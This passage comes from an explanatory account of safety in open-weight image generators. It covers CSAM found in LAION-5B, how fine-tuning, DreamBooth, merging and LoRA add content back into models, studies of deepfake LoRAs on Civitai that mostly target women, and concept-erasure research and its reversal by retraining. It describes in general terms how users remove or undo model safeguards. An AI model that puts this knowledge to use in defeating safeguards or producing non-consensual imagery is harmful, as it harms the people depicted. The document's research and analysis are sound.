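Mostaque had worried about a model combining two kinds of legal picture. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B also linked to pictures of real abuse. He found more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, about a third of them confirmed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024).

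That is about one entry in two million, which is not very reassuring because each picture records a crime against a child. The pictures also appeared repeatedly, and an earlier article by 404 Media quotes a warning that such repetition reinforces images of specific victims.

LAION replied that its datasets contain only links to pictures on the public web, and that it had developed filters to remove illegal content before release, but the filters had evidently missed some. LAION took the dataset offline and in August 2024 published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with thousands of links removed. In its announcement, LAION argued that an organisation with limited resources cannot correct everything on the public web by itself, and that it needed partners with more expertise.

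The cleaned list helps developers train new models, but it doesn't change models already trained on the old list, including the Stable Diffusion 1 series. That series had no filter like the strict cutoff for version 2.0, which probably excluded many of these pictures along with legal pornography, a year before anyone had identified them. Thiel's report therefore recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards, where feasible. Runway deleted version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, but people had been copying and retraining it for almost two years, and copies stayed online.

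### Easier to add than to remove

After the release of version 2.0, Mostaque told users that it is difficult to remove something a model has learned but much easier to add something. The ease of adding material is the main weakness of filtered data, because anyone with suitable pictures can continue the training.

Stability AI saw this as a reason to filter, arguing that a company unsure about some content should leave it out and let others add it. Mostaque compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base that the community could top as it liked. He was talking about artists' styles and celebrities, but he gave the same answer to people who wanted sexual images back, so the filter delayed their access to a model that could generate them.

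People disagreed about how long the delay would be. The Algorithmic Bridge doubted that users could restore what the new text encoder had lost, because retraining an encoder is expensive and Stability AI, unlike them, had thousands of A100 chips. One of its readers thought that only companies could afford to train art styles and NSFW content back in. But Mostaque was recommending DreamBooth, a cheap form of fine-tuning that teaches a model a particular subject. It needs five to ten pictures, according to Microsoft's catalogue page *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, which offers DreamBooth for the filtered model.

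## Uncensored checkpoints and LoRA add-ons

Mostaque was right that adding material to a model is easy. Hobbyists were retraining Stable Diffusion before version 2.0 came out, and they soon found ways to do it with a couple of dozen pictures and share the result as a small file.

Unlike removing the safety checker, retraining changes what the U-Net can generate, because it changes the weights. The model can then produce things it used to produce badly or not at all, which can include whatever the developer kept out of the training data.

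Retraining a Stable Diffusion model and removing its safety checker are independent changes, and a user could have either without the other. Waifu Diffusion, which hobbyists made by training Stable Diffusion further on anime-style pictures, still had the original safety checker in its files.

### Fine-tuning, DreamBooth and merging

Full fine-tuning continues the original training with new captioned pictures, such as the chest X-rays in the radiology project, and adjusts all of the U-Net's parameters. It produces a complete new checkpoint, whose U-Net alone takes up about 3.4 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. Training needs several times that much memory because the program also stores a correction and some running averages for every parameter.

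Nataniel Ruiz and colleagues introduced DreamBooth, the method that Mostaque recommended, in August 2022. A user who wants pictures of one dog supplies a handful of photographs and a caption that combines an unusual word with "dog". Training ties the unusual word, often called a trigger word, to that animal. With so few examples, the model could start drawing every dog as this one, so training also includes pictures of other dogs that the model generated beforehand. The user can then ask for the dog on the moon, even though no photograph showed it there. In its basic form, DreamBooth produces a full-size checkpoint for every subject.

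Merging needs no training at all. The program takes two finished checkpoints and computes a weighted average of each pair of matching parameters:

merged = (1 − a) × first + a × second

If a parameter is 0.20 in one checkpoint and 0.40 in the other, and a is 0.25, the merged value is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.25. Merging works because both checkpoints usually descend from the same original, so a given parameter has much the same function in each. Averaging two unrelated networks would produce a model that outputs only noise. An ordinary computer can merge two checkpoints in minutes, and the new file doesn't show which checkpoints it was made from unless its maker adds that information.

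### How LoRA works

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Edward Hu and colleagues devised it in 2021 for language models. Much of the computation in a U-Net consists of multiplying by matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. For one such matrix W, LoRA uses

W' = W + BA

where W' is the matrix that the program uses to generate pictures. W stays fixed, and training adjusts only B and A. B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so their product has the same shape as W even though they contain far fewer numbers.

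Suppose W is a 768 × 768 matrix, which has 589,824 numbers. A rank-8 add-on has a 768 × 8 matrix B and an 8 × 768 matrix A. Each contains 6,144 numbers, so the add-on has 12,288 in total, about 2% as many as W. Its size grows in proportion to the rank, and at rank 384 it would be as large as W.

This saving limits the changes LoRA can make to a matrix. For example, at rank 1, let B be the column (1, 2, 3) and A the row (4, 5, 6). Their product is a 3 × 3 matrix with the rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18). Six numbers produce nine, but every row is a multiple of the first. Likewise, at rank 8, all 768 rows of the correction are mixtures of the same eight rows. Adding a new face or drawing style seems possible within this limit, presumably because the original model can already draw faces and brushstrokes.

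If the 2% ratio held throughout the U-Net, an add-on would contain about 18 million numbers and take up 72 megabytes, against 3.4 gigabytes for the U-Net. People usually adapt only some of the matrices, which makes the files even smaller. A hobbyist can keep hundreds of them with one checkpoint, and a website can store and send them cheaply.

LoRAs are also easy to combine, since each one is something to add. A user might load one for a watercolour style and another for a cartoon character, each at a chosen strength:

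W' = W + 0.8 × B₁A₁ + 0.5 × B₂A₂

Setting both strengths to 0 restores the original model exactly. An add-on made for one checkpoint often works on related checkpoints because their matrices have the same shapes.

This matters for safety because the harmful combination may exist only when a user loads the LoRA and the checkpoint together on their own computer. Someone can train a LoRA of a real person entirely on ordinary portraits, and a checkpoint retrained on explicit pictures need not contain anyone recognisable.

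Sharing also means that only one person has to do the training that undoes a safeguard in the weights, because everyone else can download the resulting file.

### NovelAI and Unstable Diffusion

NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-assisted storytelling, added an image generator on 3 October 2022. Its model was one of the best early retrained models, and its maker, Anlatan, meant to keep it on its own servers. Anlatan had trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on pictures from Danbooru, an archive of anime illustrations that users had often reposted from the artists' own pages. In a technical blog post, NovelAI also described changes to the architecture, such as using the output of the second-to-last layer of CLIP's text encoder instead of the last.

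Three days after the launch, someone breached the company's systems and its source code leaked. The model itself was soon in circulation too. In a takedown notice to the code-hosting site GitHub, which published it at the end of November, Anlatan (2022) complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. The notice listed 23 further copies of that user's project. (Danbooru had meanwhile stated that it did not condone NovelAI's use of artists' work.)

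Until the leak, NovelAI controlled its models much as OpenAI controlled DALL-E 2, but nothing it did on its servers could affect the leaked copies. Around December 2024, the company partly gave in and published the weights of its oldest anime model for research and personal use. The release contained only the U-Net and the autoencoder, and NovelAI told users to copy any other parts they needed from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

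In November 2022, Unstable Diffusion, the Discord community for sexual pictures, was receiving over $2,500 a month from several hundred donors on the membership site Patreon, according to TechCrunch's *Meet Unstable Diffusion, the group trying to monetize AI porn generators*. Its team had grown to more than 13 people in two months. The group then asked for $25,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter to train a new model on 75 million pictures. GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter* reports that it planned to use roughly equal numbers of anime and cosplay pictures, artworks from portfolio sites such as ArtStation, and photographs.

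Unstable Diffusion's campaign had easily raised more than $56,000 from 867 backers, about $65 each, when Kickstarter suspended it in December. *Kickstarter shut down the campaign for AI porn group Unstable Diffusion* (2022) explains that the backers got all their money back because Kickstarter pays out only when a campaign finishes.

Pornography may not have been the main problem. Kickstarter's *Our Current Thinking on the Use of AI-Generated Image Software*, which does not mention the group, considers whether a project copies artists' work, including through training data they never agreed to, and whether it exploits a community or puts anyone at risk. Artists were protesting against AI pictures on ArtStation the same month, and Kotaku thought the campaign had simply come at the right moment to make Kickstarter examine its policies.

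The group had planned as if a good pornographic model needed tens of millions of pictures and a large budget. In the following years, hobbyists mostly made small add-ons instead, producing thousands of them without central funding.

### The growth of Civitai

People shared many of those add-ons on Civitai, a website for retrained models. A company in Boise, Idaho, opened the site in November 2022. Reddit users who compared it with Hugging Face liked being able to see at a glance what each model did, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). Civitai also directed visitors to an outside service where they could try open models without installing anything.

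By August 2023 Civitai appeared to have tens of thousands of models and an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that in November 2024 the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million unique visitors a month. One visitor can make many visits, so these figures don't show that traffic fell. The company had raised over $5 million, some of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

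*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that creators usually train these models on small collections of pictures they have put together themselves, and mostly do not disclose what is in them. Many creators never had to undo the strict filter in Stable Diffusion 2, because they kept building on an earlier version without it, which took less work than retraining one that had it. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) analyzed Civitai and found that version 1.5 was the most common base for LoRAs two and a half years after Runway released it.

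### What the shared models are for

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, is the most detailed study of such models. It examines their names, tags, descriptions and download figures. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images.

In one part of the study, they searched Hugging Face and Civitai for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name. Flux, released in August 2024, is a family of open-weight image models from Black Forest Labs, which several of Stable Diffusion's developers founded. The team excluded rarely used models, plain copies of the base models and, on Civitai, everything except LoRAs, then labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. They classed a model as a deepfake model if its name or description showed that it was for making pictures of an identifiable person, and as a sexual model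 if its name advertised explicit content.

| Models | Hugging Face | Civitai | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, deepfake | 0.28% | 11% | 7.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, sexual | 4.6% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Flux, deepfake | 14.5% | 35% | 29% |
| Flux, sexual | 3.4% | 5.3% | 4.8% |

About 90% of the 10,991 Stable Diffusion variants had a stated purpose other than deepfakes or sexual content, as did 69% of the Flux variants. Among the Stable Diffusion variants, 810 were deepfake models and 411 were sexual ones, with 127 counted as both. Cartoons and games are among the most frequent subjects in Civitai's tags, so many of the remaining models are probably for ordinary fan art. However, the labels are based on what creators wrote, and some models with neutral names will also make explicit pictures.

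Sexual models attracted disproportionate interest on Hugging Face, where they made up 4.6% of the Stable Diffusion variants but 9.3% of the downloads.

Deepfake models were four times as common among Flux variants as among Stable Diffusion variants. The gap appears on each website separately, so the mix of websites cannot explain it. Hawkins and colleagues point to Flux's better pictures and to its transformer architecture, which they say made fine-tuning cheaper. They also say fine-tuning was too costly and difficult to be widespread before 2024, but Civitai already had tens of thousands of models in August 2023, a year before Flux existed. Picture quality therefore seems the more likely reason for the gap.

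The search method may also have exaggerated the difference, because it found only models that had their base model in the name. Someone who makes a Flux version of an existing celebrity LoRA has a reason to put "Flux" in the title, while the older file may have only the celebrity's name. The search method does not as easily explain the trend within Flux, where the proportion of deepfake models among new LoRAs on Civitai rose steadily after August and reached 44.3% in December 2024.

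### Models of real people

The name search found fewer than 1,900 deepfake models on Civitai. A second search, for all models on the site that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", found 34,439. These models had 14.9 million downloads in total, and 80% of the models were LoRAs. The first appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened. Users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone.

Almost all the targets were women. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Judging by the names, 96% of the 2,083 hand-labelled deepfake models from both websites also targeted women.

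The term "celebrity" was used loosely. More than 1,000 of the models had tags that referred to Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Many creators wrote that they had used as few as 20 pictures of the person, and almost anyone with a social media account can unintentionally provide that many.

One online tutorial claimed that the training takes fifteen minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. That was a high-end card, so the study's remark that a consumer laptop is enough is optimistic. But only the person who trains the LoRA needs such a card, and the finished file works on any machine that can run the base model.

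A small group of users uploaded many of the 34,439 models, which came from 2,804 accounts. Half of the accounts had uploaded only one model, and one had uploaded 975. Tips from other users totaled about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model, so they can hardly have been the main motive.

It is much less clear how many of these models people used for sexual pictures. About 14.5% had the tag "sexy", which could mean many things, while only 77 had the tag "nude" and 46 had "nsfw". Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so creators had reason to leave off explicit tags, and the low counts are weak evidence that few models were used this way. A few creators were open about it, including one who wrote that the model had learned from NSFW pictures and so tended to produce them.

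Downloads are no better as a measure of harm. One download may lead to thousands of pictures or none, and the same person can download a file twice. Hawkins and colleagues add that their count depends on creators tagging models accurately and leaves out models that people trained and kept private. They suspect that the most serious abuse, including sexual images of children, mostly involves these private models. The study does show that models of thousands of women were easy to download, and that none of the model descriptions it examined mentioned the subject's consent.

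### Paid requests

From October 2023, Civitai users could post requests, called bounties, and offer payment in the site's virtual currency, which cost a dollar per thousand units. Ghosh and Menczer of Indiana University and DeVerna of Stanford collected 4,847 of these requests, posted through the end of January 2025.

About 62% of the requests were for LoRAs and 30% for finished images, so most people wanted a tool that they and others could reuse.

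The team counted a request as NSFW if Civitai had given any of its example pictures one of the three strongest ratings, or if the text asked for such content. By this measure, 48% were NSFW. The paper's abstract calls them a majority of all bounties, but they exceeded half only in the weekly figures, from September 2024. Fictional characters were the next largest theme, at 30%.

The definition of NSFW was broad, since the mildest of the three ratings also covers partial nudity and graphic violence. The team ran the example pictures through OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged about 31% of the requests that included pictures. The growth over time is more informative than the exact level, because the team applied the same definition throughout.

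Ghosh and colleagues found 323 requests for deepfakes of real people, of which 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Only 24 counted as NSFW, which is probably an undercount. For requests with explicit example pictures, the language model used to find deepfakes had only the title and description to go on, because such models refused to process the pictures. Also, a request for a respectable-looking LoRA of an actress doesn't show how the buyer will use it.

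In three cases the requester claimed to be the person in the pictures. When other users questioned a fourth request, the requester claimed to be married to the woman pictured. Nobody could check any of these claims, and the woman had no way to confirm the marriage or refuse the request.

Payments were small, averaging $6.00 for NSFW requests and $5.30 for others. Recorded payments totaled about $27,000, but some requesters also seem to have paid people outside the system, which would make the true total higher. The most active fifth of requesters posted about half of the requests. Deepfake requests were slightly more concentrated, with 56% coming from the most active fifth.

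### Counts from 2026

Searching for models by a "Celebrity" tag or a list of famous names misses models of people who aren't famous, such as a classmate. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) instead studied posts made over 41 days in early 2026 on a 4chan board where users ask each other for fake nudes. Of the 24,105 pictures and videos they identified, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities.

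The paper presents this as a large shift from the 4.7% reported in an earlier study, but much of the difference may come from the sites' rules, since the website in the earlier study allowed only celebrities as targets. The classifier used to identify famous people was right in 88% of test cases. Even allowing generously for its errors, ordinary people would make up a large share of the targets on this board.

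Users of the board also shared links to 4,216 retrained models, 1,451 of which their publishers had explicitly labeled NSFW. Cui and colleagues found that 864 of those were LoRAs of particular people, almost all of them famous women. The people who appear to be at risk therefore differ considerably depending on whether one looks at the models or the pictures. A LoRA of an actress is worth sharing because many strangers want it, but hardly anyone besides its maker wants one of a private person. Newer tools can also work from a single photograph, without training on the person.

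In the widest count so far, from September 2026, Wang, Xu and Lin (*Monet*, 2026) searched eight model-sharing websites for image models whose creators openly advertised a purpose that at least one of the sites prohibited or restricted. They found 23,947, of which 22,806 (95%) were LoRAs. Only 211 were known to be merges, but merging leaves no trace and many creators may not have mentioned it.

The paper defines "harmful" models broadly. About 76% were for sexual content and 38% were for copyrighted characters, with some models in both groups. Two of the earliest, from October 2022, drew characters from Naruto and Pokémon. The total counts each version of a model separately, and about 41% of the entries were ones that one website had copied from another.

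Only 935 of the models were for depicting real people, compared with 34,439 in the Oxford study. The drop does not show that people stopped making such models, because the two studies searched differently, one by tag and the other by keywords such as "nudify", and because Civitai had extended a ban on depicting real people from bounties to the whole site in May 2025.

Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 were the base for 4,812 of the models, more than a fifth of those whose creators named a base. Illustrious was the largest family, with 7,917 models, and Pony had 4,779. Both are retrained versions of Stability AI's later model SDXL, so a LoRA for either one adjusts a model that somebody had already changed. They became popular enough for people to treat them as base models.

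Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of the retraining. They gave 34 prompts for harmful pictures to 170 of the retrained models and 18 base models, and had another AI model rate the harmfulness of the results from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07. The retrained models averaged 3.12 on the same prompts, 3.42 on the prompts that matched their advertised purpose, and 3.49 when their trigger words were added to those matching prompts.

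The last two scores cover a different mix of prompts, so they are only roughly comparable with the first. The ratings also do not measure resemblance to a particular person, which is what a celebrity LoRA is made to produce. Still, the increase is modest. Much of the ability to make harmful pictures was already in the models people started from, although some of those may have been retrained versions like Illustrious and Pony.

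## Writing the safeguard into the model's weights

Concept erasure means changing a model's weights so that it no longer readily produces a chosen kind of content. A developer can do this before release with the same retraining technique that hobbyists use to add material to checkpoints. The change is part of the file people download, so it works in any program that runs the file, whereas the safety checker and safety guidance worked only in programs that included them. Erasure also takes much less computation than retraining on filtered data, because the developer can start from a finished model.

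### Erased Stable Diffusion

Much of the later work builds on Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). They wanted to safeguard downloadable models without the expense of retraining them on filtered images.

ESD needs no training pictures. The developer supplies a short phrase for the unwanted concept, such as "nudity", and the model's own knowledge of the concept does the rest. The program keeps two copies of the U-Net, the frozen original and one that it trains. In each step, the copy in training produces a partly denoised picture from the phrase. The frozen original then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the phrase and once with an empty prompt, and the program combines the two predictions into a target:

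target = unconditional − η × (conditional − unconditional)

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. Training brings the second copy's own prediction for the phrase closer to the target by reducing the squared error, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026), a paper on erasure in newer models, writes out in full. In the notation of Stable Diffusion's original training, it is

‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − target‖²

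where c is the phrase. The original training minimised the same kind of error, but with the actual noise in place of the target.

Suppose that for one number in the latent the original predicts 0.10 with an empty prompt and 0.15 with "nudity". With η = 1, the target is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the erased model learns to move as far away from nudity as the original moved towards it. Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference as usual. With a guidance scale of 7.5, the original gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.05 = 0.475 and the erased model gives 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.05 − 0.10) = −0.275. In general, putting the target into the guidance formula gives

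guided prediction = unconditional − s × η × (conditional − unconditional)

This assumes that training hits the target exactly and leaves the unconditional prediction unchanged, which is only roughly true. But it shows how ESD moves a correction from the sampling code into the weights. Safety guidance calculates the difference between the unsafe and unconditional predictions in every round and subtracts it. ESD uses that difference only during training. Afterwards, an ordinary pipeline with the usual formula steers away from nudity because the U-Net's own predictions already include the subtraction. The program doesn't need a third prediction, which would slow it down, and the user has no setting to turn off or adjust.

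The effect depends on which weights the developer trains. To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues changed only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the U-Net, so that the change would mainly affect prompts naming the artist. When they trained the other layers instead, erasing Van Gogh's style also partly erased other artists' styles. They wanted this wider effect for nudity, because Stable Diffusion often produced it when the prompt hadn't asked for it.

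### The 2023 tests and the cost to other pictures

Gandikota and colleagues generated one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and counted the images in which a detector found exposed body parts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796, or 17%. Version 2.0, with its filtered training data, produced 417, and the erased copy of version 1.4 produced 134. The erasure took 1,000 training steps, compared with 1.4 million for the base model of version 2.0.

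Stronger erasure removed more nudity but damaged other pictures. The team generated 1,000 pictures of each of ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls, and checked how often an image classifier still recognised them:

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

At η = 1, pictures from everyday captions had a slightly better FID than the original model's (13.68 against 14.50). The team suggested this was because the real photographs in the comparison contained no nudity. Raising η to 3 removed the last nine points of nudity but worsened the FID to 17.27.

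They also made ten models, each with one of the objects erased. On average, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78% to 13% on the erased object and from 78% to 63% on the other nine. The French horn disappeared almost completely. The church mostly survived. Its accuracy fell only from 74% to 54%, and sometimes the model just left out the crosses. Erasure can apparently remove the features that make a concept easy to recognise and leave much of the rest.

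In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues later studied offensive words that appear inside pictures, such as on a sign. In their tests, ESD garbled harmless words along with offensive ones. Their measure of spelling errors, where higher is worse, rose from 3.24 to 5.34 for harmless words and from 3.60 to 6.90 for offensive ones. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could barely spell before erasure, so these results give little evidence of what erasure would do to a newer model.

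The abstract of the ESD paper says of the method that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but the body says only that users cannot *easily* circumvent it. The tests with nudity prompts support the weaker claim for people who use the erased checkpoint unmodified, but they did not include retraining. Stability AI had also already published version 1.4, so nobody had to use an erased copy. Erasure makes more sense for a model that has not yet been released.

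### Direct Unlearning Optimization

ESD starts from a phrase, so a model that no longer responds to one word for nudity may still respond to a synonym or a computer-optimised prompt. In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) therefore trained on pictures. Their method, DUO, is designed to remove the visual features, whatever words lead to them.

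A model trained only to avoid a picture of a naked woman in a forest might also lose the ability to generate women and forests. To prevent this, the team paired each unsafe picture with a safe version. They made the safe version by adding noise to the unsafe picture until mainly its rough layout remained, then denoising it with guidance away from nudity. The two pictures differ mostly in the clothing, so the model can learn from them to remove nudity and keep the rest.

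DUO then uses direct preference optimization, a way of training on pairs of better and worse examples that researchers first used for language models. The program adds noise to both pictures and measures how well the U-Net in training predicts it, compared with the original U-Net. Let m be the increase in error on the unsafe picture minus the increase in error on the safe one. Training minimises

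−log σ(β × m)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. (The paper's printed formula has a plus sign in the part for the unsafe picture, where its explanation has a minus.) At the start the two U-Nets are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the new U-Net gets worse at unsafe pictures relative to safe ones.

The number β controls how far the model moves from the original. When m reaches 0.01, for example, the loss is still 0.08 with β = 250 but only 0.007 with β = 500, so at the higher setting further change can reduce the loss only slightly. A separate term keeps the new U-Net's prediction for pure noise close to the original's, which helps preserve unrelated pictures.

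Park and colleagues tested DUO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against three kinds of attack. It blocked nearly 90% of attempts to generate nudity with each kind. In one, the attacker had access to the weights, but none of the three involved retraining the model. With β = 250, FID on everyday captions was 13.59, almost the same as the original model's 13.52, and the pictures matched their captions about as well as the original's did.

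Violence was harder to remove, so the team had to split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, train a separate correction for each, and merge the four. With β = 500, erasing violence raised the FID to 18.28. The team warned that DUO could affect harmless things that look very similar to the erased ones, and recommended using it with data filtering or a safety checker.

DUO stores its changes as a LoRA. If a developer published that file separately, it would be another safeguard that users could leave out. Park and colleagues advised developers of open models to apply the changes before releasing the weights.

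### Weights that resist retraining

Researchers have recovered erased content from models like these. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that retraining a model on seemingly unrelated pictures can also bring the content back unintentionally. This is a particular problem for open models, because people download them partly to retrain them.

In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to make it harder to retrain a model to produce explicit images after that ability has been erased. Their training program repeatedly makes a temporary copy of the erased model, retrains the copy on explicit pictures, and measures what it has relearned. It then adjusts the original model so that the same retraining would work less well.

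The method also tries to damage the model if someone retrains it to produce explicit pictures. Retraining shifts the weights in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. Gao and colleagues push the direction for explicit pictures to more than 90 degrees from the direction for related harmless pictures, such as ordinary pictures of women, so a step that improves the explicit pictures makes the harmless ones worse. They call this self-destruction, though it affects only related concepts and only happens when the retraining uses the unwanted material.

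Their tests allowed the user to retrain the model, unlike the tests of ESD and DUO. They combined their method with several erasure methods, including ESD; SDD, which trains the model to treat the unwanted phrase like an empty prompt; UCE, which calculates new cross-attention weights directly, without training; and RECE, which repeats UCE for whatever still evokes the concept. The table gives the percentage of pictures with nudity, on prompts for which the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 97%. The last two columns show results from the end of the longest retraining runs.

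| Erasure | Version | Before retraining | After harmless pictures | After explicit pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | ordinary | 6 | 15 | 35 |
| ESD | resistant | 0 | 4 | 26 |
| SDD | ordinary | 1 | 18 | 54 |
| SDD | resistant | 0 | 8 | 49 |
| UCE | ordinary | 17 | 27 | 37 |
| UCE | resistant | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| RECE | ordinary | 5 | 8 | 23 |
| RECE | resistant | 4 | 6 | 13 |

The resistant versions did best after harmless retraining. Someone who teaches the resistant ESD model a watercolour style, for example, would probably not bring much nudity back by accident, and Gao and colleagues found that such retraining did not hurt the quality of ordinary pictures. Under deliberate retraining, the method slowed relearning, which Gao and colleagues describe as its aim. The resistant version of SDD still ended up almost as bad as the ordinary one. With ESD, the share of nude pictures was still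 rising at the last measurement, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

Later work has tried to make the change more permanent. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that retraining can reverse the leading erasure methods based on fine-tuning, and proposes a replacement that works through memorisation. *Patronus* (2025) changes both the U-Net and the decoder. It trains the U-Net to predict zero noise in unsafe pictures, so the scheduler has nothing to remove, and trains the decoder to output zeros for them. The safety checker also set every pixel to zero, but *Patronus* builds the blanking into parts that the pipeline needs for every picture. A further stage of training simulates fine-tuning on one set of unsafe pictures and uses another set to check that the blanking survives.

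A developer can prepare the weights only for kinds of retraining that someone has thought to simulate. The user chooses the training images, the method and the length of training after the developer can no longer change the file.

*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) also reports that the ESD objective is still a central building block, but that researchers designed and tested most erasure methods on older models like Stable Diffusion 1. Many newer models use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself. Kumar and colleagues could not apply ESD to Stable Diffusion 3 for this reason. Researchers have begun to adapt erasure to such models, including the Flux family from Black Forest Labs.

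### How the Flux releases divide the protection

The Flux models, made by some of Stable Diffusion's developers, are the closest thing to a second attempt. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the model card for a 32-billion-parameter network, describes safeguards at every stage. The company filtered several categories of NSFW pictures out of the training data and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a nonprofit that fights online abuse, to remove known child sexual abuse material. It then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, both in response to typed prompts and in edits to uploaded photographs. The aim resembles that of concept erasure, though the card does not identify the method.

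The release also includes filters for prompts and generated images, and its licence requires people to use filters or review the output by hand. Before release, outside testers used about 2,800 prompts to try to make the final version produce sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images. The company then based its release decision on the results.

| Stage | Stable Diffusion 1 | FLUX.2 [dev] |
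|---|---|---|
| Training data | Explicit pictures left in | Filters for NSFW pictures and known abuse material |
| Further training for safety | None | Several rounds |
| Supplied filter | Safety checker for finished pictures | Filters for prompts and pictures |
| Testing before release | Twelve days of access for researchers, the last three with the checker | Outside tests of successive versions |

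The bottom half of the table matters less to a home user than the top half. The FLUX.2 filters are still separate from the weights that generate pictures, so a program can leave them out, as it could the safety checker. Black Forest Labs says it may contact known users at random to check whether they have filters in place, but it can hardly do this for someone using the model privately at home.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports results for five FLUX.2 models and several competitors on nearly 4,000 prompts. People rather than classifiers judged the output. The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many failures as other popular open-weight models, and further training had cut failures by 77% to 98% from earlier versions of the same models. The smallest models, which the company expected most people to run at home, failed least often.

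These are good results, but the company commissioned the tests and published relative figures, so readers cannot tell how often a prompt succeeded. If further training removed 77% to 98% of the failures, as the second result suggests, the earlier versions must have failed about four to fifty times as often, even though the company had already filtered their training data. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from fine-tuning, which the erasure research has found to be the easiest kind of change to reverse.

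Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the tests "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", meaning retraining or LoRAs. It expects its safeguards to raise the skill, data and computing power that a malicious user would need. That is plausible, especially with filtered training data, but the published results cannot confirm it. The company also notes that nobody can fully withdraw a released model if a weakness turns up later.

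The newer models continue the same approach to data. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires, describes FLUX 3's training images as safety-filtered. But the company also wants people to retrain its models. In October 2026 it released an open-weight version with a base checkpoint that the company's *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes as "built for fine-tuning", and popular tools could train LoRAs for it from the first day. The compressed version runs on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. Companies can also license the weights of FLUX 3.1 Image, released on 3 December, and adapt them to their own data, according to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026). A shop that wants consistent pictures of its products has good reason to do this. It would be hard to build a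 model that allows such changes but reliably resists harmful ones, since both adjust the same weights.

### Changing the interface and changing the model

If Stability AI had put the protection in the weights in 2022, people who installed AUTOMATIC's web UI would have kept it, because the interface would have loaded the same U-Net as every other program. People who assembled a pipeline by hand or switched to new software years later would have kept it too. Users who did not want to see nudity would not have had to rely on the interface's author to add a safeguard.

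Building the safeguard into the weights also helps protect people who might be shown in the pictures. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish harm to viewers, such as deception, from harm to the person shown, which does not depend on whether anyone believes the picture is real. A model that draws nude bodies badly, or not at all, hinders a user who wants to make a fake nude but lacks the skill or patience to change the model.

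Some users do change models, however. Qiwei and colleagues report that DreamBooth and LoRA, which alter a model's weights, are now standard tools in the communities that make sexual images of real people. The safeguard fails if these users retrain the model to remove it, load an add-on that someone else has trained on explicit pictures, or go back to a Stable Diffusion 1 checkpoint that never had it.

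## Licences, hosting platforms and laws

Nobody can add a safeguard to a Stable Diffusion 1 checkpoint that is already on someone's home computer. The remaining controls apply to people and companies. The model's licence sets conditions for using it, hosting platforms decide which files and tools to carry, and laws punish people for certain pictures and, increasingly, for the tools that make them.

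### The OpenRAIL-M licence

An Open RAIL ("responsible AI licence") lets anyone use and share a model free of charge but forbids certain uses, according to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*. BigScience, an international research project, wrote an early licence of this type for its language model BLOOM, and Stable Diffusion's developers adapted it for images.

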